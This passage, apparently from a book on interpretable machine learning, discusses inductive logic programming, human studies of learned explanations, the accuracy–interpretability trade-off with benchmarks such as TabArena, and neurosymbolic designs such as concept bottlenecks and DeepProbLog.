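ILP rules can also refer to themselves. Cropper and Dumančić give a program three words and their last letters, such as "machine" and "e". From these examples, it can learn that the last letter of a word is its first letter if nothing follows, and otherwise the last letter of the rest of the word. This rule works on words of any length. In a drug design study from 1992, an ILP program called Golem learned rules that a chemist can read and dispute. They predict when one drug would be more active than another, based on conditions such as how flexible the chemical group at position 3 is.

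The number of possible rules is infinite unless the user restricts them, for example by limiting how many conditions a rule can have. A recent program, Popper, learns from its failures. If a rule covers a negative example, every more general rule will cover it too, so Popper can eliminate those rules too, much as CORELS discards every continuation of a bad partial list. *HyDI* (2026) uses Popper to classify chemicals, partly because Popper can handle errors in the data by weighing the length of the rules against their mistakes.

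Search is still the main obstacle. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to learn rules for tasks such as building towers from human demonstrations. Learning a whole task at once would require so much background knowledge that the search might never finish. Popper therefore learns a series of smaller concepts, such as which materials can go on which level, and each one becomes background knowledge for the next. Someone has to choose those concepts and their order, so the method still needs a little of the old knowledge engineering.

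### Do the rules teach people anything?

ILP researchers have also tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people to do better after studying what a program has learned. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report the first demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They disguised the grandparent relation as made-up chemistry, so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about families, and asked 22 students to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen tried to write it down, and only one got it right. The other 21 students answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly before they saw the rules that an ILP program had learned from the same examples, and 5.24 afterward.

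Practice might explain some of that gain, but probably not most of it. Another 21 students saw the rules without trying the problem first and scored 4.33, which was not significantly lower. All the students had studied logic and Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in, so other people might have learned much less.

In another experiment, with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues found that students who could say what a rule defined were better at applying it. For the rule that defined "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, and those who got the name wrong averaged 3.08. Students may have been able to name the rule because they already understood it. Still, uninformative names are a practical problem for ILP, because some programs invent intermediate concepts and give them labels like "p1". Drew McDermott recommended such labels to keep researchers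 honest, but readers then have to work out the meaning themselves.

Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players try to control three territories on one island or three with the same resource. A player has a "pair" when they control two of the three and the third is still free. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, chosen from 90 for their middling initial scores. Half saw explanations based on rules a program had learned, and the rest saw only the correct moves.

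| Type of position | Learned rule, in brief | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete the three | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better than the other group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, which the opponent has to block, then win in two | Scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

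Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to take in and using it is easier than solving the problem without it. These conditions are close to Michie's "human window". The first rule fails the second condition, because completing a line is easy without it. The third rule is too long, and people who remember only part of it may do worse than if they had never seen it. The evidence is limited, though. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because most adults already knew the game.

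If long rules are the problem, teaching them in parts might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) with people who had no programming background. Those who learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort understood the task better than those who learned to sort first.

Language models could save experts the work of putting learned rules into English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a learned strategy for finding a fault in a circuit, which is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the list of possible causes. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated explanations produced this way above the hand-made templates of earlier studies. But among the 144 people in the analysis, those who read the models' explanations did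 no better than those who had no explanation. Short explanations by experts seemed to help people who had started well, but only in an exploratory analysis. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones might write better explanations. The study is still a good reason to test explanations on people, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recommends, rather than rely on language models' ratings.

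### Formulas, and suggestions from language models

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. The user supplies building blocks such as addition, multiplication and powers. A typical program then generates many random formulas, keeps those that best balance error against length, changes and recombines them, and repeats. Given the planets' distances from the sun (a, in multiples of Earth's) and the lengths of their years (T, in Earth years), such a program can find T = a^1.5, which is Kepler's third law. The formula gives 1.88 years for Mars, at a distance of 1.524, and it also works for planets much farther out than any in the data. An EBM's curve, by contrast, isn't constrained by data beyond the last data point. With noisy data, however, many short formulas fit about equally well, so a short formula that fits isn't necessarily a law of nature.

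Language models can now suggest what these programs should try. CAAFE, which Hollmann, Müller and Hutter introduced in 2023, gives a language model a description of a table and asks for new columns. For the lender, it might suggest dividing the monthly repayment by monthly income. The program keeps a new column only if it improves predictions on cases held back from training. LLM-SR, from 2024, has a language model propose the form of an equation, and an ordinary fitting procedure then finds the constants. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) does something similar for whole algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests determine which changes to keep.

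The language model takes no part in the final model's computation, so the trace remains faithful even though nobody can interpret the language model. But the language model's stated reason for a suggestion is only plausible text. And if it suggests hundreds of columns, a few will probably pass the test by chance.

### Meaningless inputs, tangled curves and long lists

All these methods require inputs that already mean something to people. A program could learn a three-leaf tree from photographs, but the tree's first test might be whether pixel 20,417 is brighter than 0.6. Anyone could follow that tree without learning anything from it. A language model can suggest new combinations of income and debt because those columns have names, but it can't do the same for pixels, which are identified only by position.

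Correlated inputs make a GAM harder to interpret. Suppose the lender's table includes both monthly and yearly income. Only the sum of the two curves affects the predictions, so the data can't show how much of the effect belongs to each. One model could put the whole effect in one curve, another could divide it evenly, and a third could have one curve that greatly lowers the predicted loss and another that raises it again. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a study of multiple sclerosis, says that training on one input at a time reduces such problems. Training this way probably makes the third outcome less likely, since the small steps tend to divide the effect between the inputs. But as with asthma and wheezing, someone who deletes one curve then removes only part of the effect.

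Learned rules also become hard to read when there are too many of them. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues mention early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames, which were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. Rule lists are also hard to read because their order matters. The 200th rule applies only to cases that none of the first 199 matched, so nobody can tell what it covers without reading those first. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which people were three times as accurate at describing what a model did when its rules had no order. A penalty on length keeps a list short, but if a task needs 500 rules, the user has to choose between a short list that makes more mistakes and an accurate one that is as hard to read as MYCIN's rule base.

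## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

Many researchers assume that a readable model always predicts worse than an unreadable one. They call this the accuracy–interpretability trade-off and often illustrate it with a chart from the defence agency DARPA's August 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart plots learning methods by performance and explainability. On it, deep learning performs best and is the least explainable, decision trees perform worst and are the most explainable, and other methods lie in between.

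Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that the chart was not based on data. Its axes have no units, and nobody had run the methods on a common problem to determine where to place them. DARPA called the explainability axis "notional" in its slides. The agency wanted to fund methods that were more explainable without performing worse, and a sketch was enough to convey that. The sketch became misleading when others reprinted it as a finding.

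### Two sources of error

The theoretical argument for the trade-off is partly correct. Every rule list with at most three rules is also a list with at most 500, so the best long list fits the old loans at least as well as the best short one. In general, if every model in a simple class S also belongs to a flexible class F, then

lowest training error in F ≤ lowest training error in S

Insisting on a readable model means discarding candidates, and that can't improve the best score among those that remain.

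But a lender wants to predict new loans, and the error on new cases has two parts:

error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which the lender could be sure of finding only with unlimited data. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. Some past loans defaulted by chance, and a flexible class has more ways to fit those defaults as if they followed a pattern.

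| Class of models | Approximation error | Estimation error | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Simple | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Flexible, much more data | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Simple, much more data | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

In the first two rows, the simple class produces the more accurate model, even though its best possible model makes twice as many mistakes as the flexible class's best. In the last two rows, the flexible class produces the more accurate model because the lender has collected enough loans to cut both estimation errors to a tenth of their earlier size.

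Theory therefore allows either result, though it suggests that readable models should do best on small, noisy data sets and fall behind as the data grow. This is only a rough guide, because very large neural networks often predict new cases well even though they are flexible enough to memorize their training data.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, whose research group developed several of the programs that search for optimal trees and rule lists, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about data whose columns already have a meaning. She writes that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and boosted trees (large collections of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list.

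She also argues that a readable model can lead to better predictions. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But reading the models revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where they came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. A benchmark can't measure this benefit because every entrant has to use the same fixed data.

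Rudin's other main example is a 2018 contest run by FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted which borrowers would default, and then explain the model. Her team submitted a readable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

In her work on many applications in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin found no high-stakes decision that required a black box. This is useful evidence, but it comes from an expert at building readable models. She admits that building them can take a lot of computing and knowledge of the subject, and that many organizations have no analysts with the right training. A hospital without such analysts might lose accuracy that her group would have kept.

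She therefore proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem, which would at least provide some measurements in place of DARPA's sketch.

### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

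Rudin explains the success of simple models by the sheer number of good models. Breiman had called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F and a margin ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest error. If the best model gets 15% of the old loans wrong and the lender accepts a margin of one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets 16% or fewer wrong. With 1,000 loans, that margin is small, because chance alone typically moves an error rate of 15% by about 1.1 points.

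Semenova, Rudin and Parr worked out the argument formally in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Suppose a share ρ of all the models in F belongs to the Rashomon set, and the simple models are spread through F as if someone had picked N of them at random. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is then approximately

1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

If one model in 1,000 is good enough and there are 5,000 simple models, the chance that at least one simple model is good enough is 99.3%. If only one model in a million is good enough, the chance is 0.5%. A simple, accurate model is therefore likely to exist when the Rashomon set, the set of models that are good enough, is large.

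Noise in the outcomes helps enlarge the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best. Suppose one loan in five turns out the opposite of what the borrower's circumstances suggest, perhaps because of an illness or an inheritance. A model that would otherwise have an error of e now has an error of 0.2 + 0.6e, so errors of 5% and 10% become 23% and 26%. The gap between the two models shrinks from five points to three, and with a margin of three points the worse model joins the set. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova and colleagues add that noise also makes flexible models generalize worse, so analysts who test on held-back cases tend to choose simpler ones.

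This would explain why readable models do well at predicting loan defaults and crimes, which depend partly on events that nobody has recorded. A weakness of the argument is that simple models are not a random sample of all models. Millions of different neural networks can recognize faces, but every three-rule list about individual pixels may be useless. Rudin presents her version as a theory, using words like "probably" and "I suspect", and warns that a good simple model may be hard to find even if it exists.

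The argument also does not guarantee that the simple model is the right one to believe. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that GAMs with similar accuracy can have very different curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes a model that appears unbiased because its curve for race is flat, but its fitting procedure favoured using few inputs and moved the effect of race into correlated ones such as zip code. Two equally accurate models can also disagree about an individual, so a lender might refuse an applicant only because it happened to pick one model rather than the other.

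### Three rules against a secret score

Rudin's best-known example is the three-rule list that CORELS learned from Broward County criminal records. The list uses only age, sex and prior offences, whereas COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use, draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin found that the two models had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

The long questionnaire gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

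COMPAS is a weak benchmark, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Because the rule list matched it, we know that courts gained no accuracy by accepting a secret model, but not how well a complicated model might do. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) provides some evidence on that. On the Broward County records, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a linear model that used only age and prior convictions was right about 67% of the time. A more flexible nonlinear model, given seven inputs, did no better. Since none of these models was right much more than two thirds of the time, the outcomes are probably noisy enough for many different models to be about equally accurate, as the Rashomon argument predicts.

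### A provable cost

In clustering, mathematicians can prove that requiring an interpretable form makes the result worse. A clustering program sorts cases into k groups without any outcomes to predict. In the version called k-medians, each group has a centre, and the goal is to minimize the total distance between the cases and their centres. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020) asked how much larger that total becomes if a small decision tree has to define the groups, with one threshold question at each branch and one leaf per group. They called the worst-case ratio between the total with the tree and the best total without it the "price of explainability".

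For example, a bank might have 20 customers who each fill in a form with ten yes-or-no questions. Ten customers each answer yes to one question, a different one for each person, and no to the rest. The other ten each answer no to one question, also different for each person, and yes to the rest. The two groups are obvious. If their centres are "all no" and "all yes", every customer differs from their centre on one answer, which makes 20 differences in total.

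A tree with two leaves can split people on only one question. Whichever question it uses, one person from each group lands on the wrong side and differs from the centre there on nine answers. The other nine people on each side differ from the centre on one answer each, so each side has 18 differences. The total is 36, which is 1.8 times the lowest possible total. As the number of questions grows, with as many people in each group as there are questions, the ratio approaches 2.

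Dasgupta and colleagues proved that 2 is the worst possible ratio for two groups. For larger k they showed that the price is at least proportional to log k and at most proportional to k, which left a wide gap. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) nearly closed it in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, where they proved that the price is never more than

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

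The formula gives a ratio of 2 for two groups, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for 100. For some data, no tree of this kind can achieve a ratio much below ln k, the natural logarithm of the number of groups k, so the formula is essentially the best possible for large k. For k-means, which uses squared distances, the worst-case ratio is much higher and grows at least in proportion to k.

Lower estimation error can't make up for the lost accuracy here, because the program only has to describe the data it already has. But these are worst cases, and the loss comes from using a tree rather than from interpretability in general. A clerk could sort the bank's customers perfectly by giving each customer one point for every yes and splitting the customers at five points.

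### Tables with meaningful columns

Recent benchmarks on tabular data provide the numbers that DARPA's chart lacked. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This means black boxes are not always more accurate, but a lender also needs to know how large the gap usually is.

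Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) provide a better measure of that in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept only the 51 that represented realistic prediction problems and met their other standards. They tested 16 kinds of model on these, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the GAM that builds its curves from small trees. They took the EBM's tuning options from its developers, so the comparison was probably fair to it.

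TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. If one method has a rating D points higher than another, its expected chance of doing better on a data set is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A method with a 400-point lead over another has a 91% chance of beating it. A random forest with default settings is assigned a rating of 1000. Elo ignores the size of a win, so Erickson and colleagues also report "improvability", which is how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, averaged over the data sets.

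| Method, tuned and ensembled (June 2025) | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| TabPFNv2, a foundation model | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

LightGBM's lead of 240 points means that it should beat the EBM on about 80% of data sets, but typically by a small margin. If the best method on some data set had an AUC of 0.900, the average improvability figures would correspond to about 0.891 for LightGBM, 0.883 for the EBM and 0.856 for the linear model. This conversion is rough because the averages also include data sets scored in other ways. On these figures, a lender who chose an EBM over boosted trees would usually lose a little accuracy. That is compatible with Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion, and some lenders would happily accept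 the loss.

The EBM's rating slightly overstates how well a readable model performs. It is for the "ensembled" version, which averages the predictions of several differently tuned models and is harder to read than a single model. With default settings, the EBM's rating was 1202 and its improvability 16.0%, but even this version averaged eight models trained on overlapping parts of the data.

The gap should be larger where the outcome depends on several inputs in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs perform worse on data dominated by interactions between inputs, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. An extreme case is an outcome that is "yes" exactly when an odd number of three facts are true. If all combinations are equally common, knowing any one or two of the facts leaves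 the odds at 50:50, so a GAM with terms for pairs can do no better than guess, while a decision tree with eight leaves gets every case right.

### Foundation models since 2025

Tabular foundation models have almost certainly widened the gap at the top of the TabArena rankings since 2025. The best known is TabPFN, a large neural network that the company Prior Labs trains on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives the trained network its old loans along with a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without any further training.

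In 2025, TabPFNv2 could handle only 33 of the 51 data sets. It led by a large margin on those, but its rating of 1414 also includes a default random forest's results on the other 18. By May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) could process a million rows and outperform every other model on TabArena. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed in September. In a table of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a rival model, TabPFN-3.5 is rated 1859, which is 183 points above the rival.

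In June 2025, the highest-rated single method led the EBM by 277 Elo points, so it should have beaten the EBM on about 83% of data sets. If the EBM's rating is still near 1292, TabPFN-3.5 leads it by about 570 points and should win on about 96%. The TabPFN-3.5 comparison is an estimate because ratings can shift when new methods are added. Elo also doesn't measure how much the errors fell.

The two kinds of error may explain this result. Simple models had an advantage on small data sets because they had less to learn. Pretraining on a vast number of artificial tables lets a network be flexible and still need few examples, which probably removes much of that advantage.

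A lender that uses TabPFN-3.5 also loses more interpretability than it would with boosted trees. Each prediction depends on the whole file of old loans and on the model's 220 million parameters, none of which were fitted to loans, so there is no separate model of the lender's business to print. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that they can compute SHAP values up to 120 times faster than before, but speed doesn't fix the problems with using SHAP as an explanation.

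Most of these results also come from random splits, where the test cases resemble the training cases. A lender has to predict next year's loans, and a hospital may want to use a model trained on another hospital's patients. On a benchmark that includes such problems, Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 was best overall, but that more conventional tuned neural networks did better on data split by group or by time and on very large tables. Those networks aren't readable either, so this finding doesn't favor the EBM, but it does suggest that a lead of 570 points may not hold in practice.

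When the test data come from a random split, a model can also score higher by learning a misleading pattern, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. Some of the accuracy that a readable model gives up may therefore come from patterns its users would not want it to rely on.

### Pixels, sound waves and words

The gap is far larger when individual inputs have no fixed meaning. The column "missed payments" means the same thing for every applicant, but a pixel that belongs to a cat in one photograph may belong to the sky in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, so a short rule about particular pixels can't reliably identify a cat. Sound has the same problem. A recording often contains 16,000 measurements per second, and a pause before a word shifts that word to a different set of measurements.

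The gap in accuracy appears even on small, tidy images. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) tested methods on handwritten digits that had been centred and scaled to the same size. A linear model over the pixels got 12% wrong, and a neural network got 0.95% wrong. A random photograph is much harder to classify. The linear model doesn't explain much either, since it has a weight for every combination of pixel and digit.

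An image model can be accurate and still partly readable if it first builds its own features. The model in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) scores each small patch of a photograph separately and averages the scores, much as a GAM adds up its curves. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images, compared with about 93% for the standard network it was adapted from. A viewer can see exactly how much each patch contributed, but not how the deep network computed each patch's score.

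Rudin describes a similar design that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat look like those of sparrows in the training images. These comparisons determine the answer, so they faithfully explain the final step. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But here too, a deep network computes how similar two bird heads are. Training a network with nearly all of its weights set to zero is more radical, because the aim is to make the deep part readable as well.

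Words are easier for an interpretable model to use than pixels because they already mean something. In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) used a linear model that weights words and pairs of words to judge whether film reviews were favourable, and it was 91.2% accurate. Large pretrained networks reach about 96%. The gap is much wider for predicting the next word, the task on which developers train language models. Researchers measure this by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On a standard collection of newspaper text, a good model based on counts of five-word sequences has a perplexity of about 141, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had already reached 20.5 in 2020. Someone can look up the counts behind each of the count-based model's predictions, but no model of that kind can hold a conversation or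 write a program.

### Who checked that the models were readable?

These comparisons measure accuracy carefully but rarely measure interpretability. Researchers usually decide in advance that linear models, trees and GAMs are interpretable and that neural networks aren't. The EBM in TabArena, for example, counts as interpretable whether a table has five columns or 500. DARPA's chart had no data on either axis, and the benchmarks have supplied data only for accuracy.

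*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) notes that interpretability has no clear definition or agreed measure, and studies how the look of a GAM's curves affects the mental effort of reading them. Kruschel and colleagues also examined their models' graphs, but only qualitatively. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* reports a user study that measured the trade-off for five common algorithms on four data sets. As its title suggests, an algorithm's name is a poor guide to how well people will understand the result. The apartment experiments had already shown that understanding depends on whether a linear model has two inputs or eight.

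An EBM with 60 curves and dozens of heatmaps for pairs of inputs may be only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, but a loan officer is unlikely to read all of it. The officer could read all of a model limited to five curves, but that model would probably lose more accuracy than the TabArena figures suggest. How much more depends on the data, so the lender would have to fit models of several sizes to its own loans and test both their accuracy and what its staff can do with them.

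## Can neural and symbolic parts be combined so that the explanation survives?

Readable models do badly on photographs because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. One response is to have a neural network process the pixels and pass named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "the digit 3", to a part that people can read. Researchers call a system neurosymbolic if it joins a neural network to explicit symbols, rules or programs. In the newest of these systems, a language model writes the readable part.

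How much of the explanation survives depends on what the network passes on.

| Design | What the network passes on | What people can follow | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | A score for each named concept | How the scores lead to the answer, if the last step is simple | Where each score came from, and what else it contains |
| Probabilistic logic program | A probability for each possible fact | Every logical step from the facts to the answer | Whether the network's "3" really means three |
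| Written program or proof | The text of the program or proof | The text, if it is short and clear enough | How the language model arrived at it |

### Concepts first, then the answer

Radiologists grade arthritis in a knee X-ray by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made networks work in the same two steps. The first part predicts the concepts c from the image x, and the second predicts the answer y from the concepts alone:

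x → c → y

To build such a model, they took an ordinary image network, resized one layer so that it had one neuron per concept, and trained it on images that people had labelled with both the concepts and the answer. In the "joint" version, training minimizes

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where the builder chooses λ. In the "independent" version, the two parts train separately.

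The design was tested on 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

| Model | Birds misidentified | Root-mean-square error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird task but not on the knee task. When the researchers pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong. The joint bottleneck did better but still got 48.2% wrong.

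People can also correct these models. If a doctor sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can change the value of that concept, and the model recalculates the grade. In a simulation that used radiologists' labels as the corrections, fixing two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

But the X-ray model was only partly readable. Its second part was a small three-layer neural network, so a doctor could see the concepts and the grade but not a simple sum connecting them. Koh and colleagues tried a linear second part. It was about as accurate as the network when no one corrected the concepts, but it improved less when someone did, and the researchers didn't know why.

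The design also brings back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because somebody has to choose the concepts and label thousands of images with them. In 2023 Oikarinen and colleagues avoided most of this work by using the language model GPT-3 to suggest concepts and a second network, which matches images with text, to score how well each image fits them. Their model identified about 72% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the standard network it was built on. But if no person has labelled images for a concept such as "bone spur", there is less reason to trust that its score measures whether a bone spur is present.

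### What else a score can carry

Even when people have labelled a concept, the network's score for it can carry information that isn't in the label. Suppose two species of bird both have black wings. The network could score "black wings" at 0.90 for one species and 0.97 for the other, and the second part could learn to tell the birds apart by that difference. Someone reading the explanation would see "black wings" both times and couldn't tell that the difference in scores had decided the answer.

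*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines this problem, called leakage, as information in the network's representation that lies outside the set of concepts. Koh and colleagues had already seen a similar problem when they set λ very low on the X-rays. The scores matched the concepts they were named after so poorly that replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly worse.

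A "hard" bottleneck reduces leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept. This works best if the concepts cover everything the task requires, which they often don't. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept as a list of numbers, which is meant to recover accuracy but may also increase leakage.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that critics have not shown leakage makes a model less interpretable when the list of concepts is incomplete. Its test model passed along 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, and the usual measures did not show it to be less interpretable. The paper adds that experts' explanations are sometimes incomplete too.

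That defence is fair when the model is used as a source of clues, but much weaker when a doctor wants to correct the model, because the unnamed numbers may also contain information about bone spurs. Koh and colleagues gave this as a reason why nobody can cleanly change a single concept in a model with a side channel.

### Adding digits with a logic program

The second part of a neurosymbolic system can also be a full logic program. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a language in which a network's outputs become facts in such a program, each with a probability. The standard example adds two handwritten digits. A person writes the rule

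addition(A, B, Z) ← digit(A, X), digit(B, Y), Z = X + Y

and the network supplies the "digit" facts. Suppose it gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 2, and the second image 0.8 of being a 2 and 0.2 of being a 1. There are two ways to get a sum of 3, so

P(sum = 3) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The program can print both. Reading the images as 1 and 2 contributes 0.72 to the total, and reading them as 2 and 1 contributes the other 0.02.

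The same formula trains the network, even if people have labelled only the sums. If the correct sum is 3, raising the probability that the first image is a 1 by 0.01 raises the probability of that sum by 0.008. Doing the same for a 2 raises it by only 0.002. Training therefore pushes the network mainly towards reading that image as a 1.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) compared this program with a plain network that learned to predict the sum directly.

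| Pairs of images for training | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The last DeepProbLog figure varied a lot between runs, but the readable part clearly improved accuracy, because the rule already contained addition and the network only had to learn ten digits. The researchers then changed the program slightly to add two-digit numbers. Using the same network with no further training, the system got 93.4% of the sums right.

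### Right answers from wrong concepts

The network can satisfy the rule without reading the digits correctly. In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues gave the network three images per example, where the third digit was the sum of the first two. The network quickly learned to call every image a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule, so they had to add a penalty for always giving the same answer.

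They also trained two networks on pictures of two coins, with labels that recorded only whether the coins showed the same side. In 100 runs, the networks failed 56 times, learned the intended solution 11 times, and learned a different solution that fitted the labels equally well 33 times, such as classifying heads as tails and tails as heads.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls these reasoning shortcuts, meaning unintended assignments of concepts that still lead to correct answers. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) separates cases like the zeros, where the network satisfies the rules trivially, from cases like the coins, where it learns a different meaning from the one the rules' author intended.

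The lender could easily create a shortcut of this kind. Suppose a network reads bank statements and decides whether each applicant has a poor payment record and whether they are overstretched. Rule 3 then refuses anyone for whom both are true. If the training data contain only statements and final decisions, the network can swap the two concepts and still get every decision right, because "A and B" is the same as "B and A". The fault appears only when the lender adds a rule that offers smaller loans to people who are overstretched but have a good payment record. The program will instead offer them to people who have a poor payment record but are not overstretched, and its trace will wrongly list them as overstretched.

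The trace is faithful to the logic program throughout, but training has attached a good name to the wrong thing. In Drew McDermott's examples, a programmer chose the misleading name.

Labelling a few examples of the concepts themselves helps a great deal. With ten extra labelled pictures, 92% of the coin runs reached the intended solution. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares images with a labelled example of each concept. On one digit task, a single example per concept raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, from 4% to 96%.

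Finding out in advance whether a task allows shortcuts is harder. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proved that deciding this is coNP-complete, so probably no method can do it quickly in every case. The lender would do better to have a loan officer check the network's two concepts against a sample of statements.

### Programs that a language model writes

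A language model can write the readable part, and then other software runs or checks it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which tests changes that language models suggest, produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It gives each machine the score

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Anyone can work out why this makes sense. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they aren't, so the rule avoids machines where a job would fill the memory and leave the processor idle.

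DeepMind reported in 2025 that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. DeepMind chose the rule over a neural network trained for the same job partly because engineers could read and debug it. Nobody knows how the language model came up with the rule, but the model isn't used when the rule runs.

In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed integrating language models more closely with Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense. They argued that language models cover almost every subject, but shallowly, and can't be relied on to reason correctly or show their sources, whereas Cyc can do both within a narrower range. A language model could translate English into Cyc's logic, and Cyc could draw the conclusions, check the model's claims and print the chain of reasoning. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, which weakens part of the argument,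 but they still can't be relied on to show their sources.

The translation is the least reliable step. If an applicant writes that she missed three payments, two of them because of the bank's mistake, and the model translates this as "missed three payments", Cyc will reason correctly from a false premise. But the premise is written down, so she can find it.

### Checked and understood

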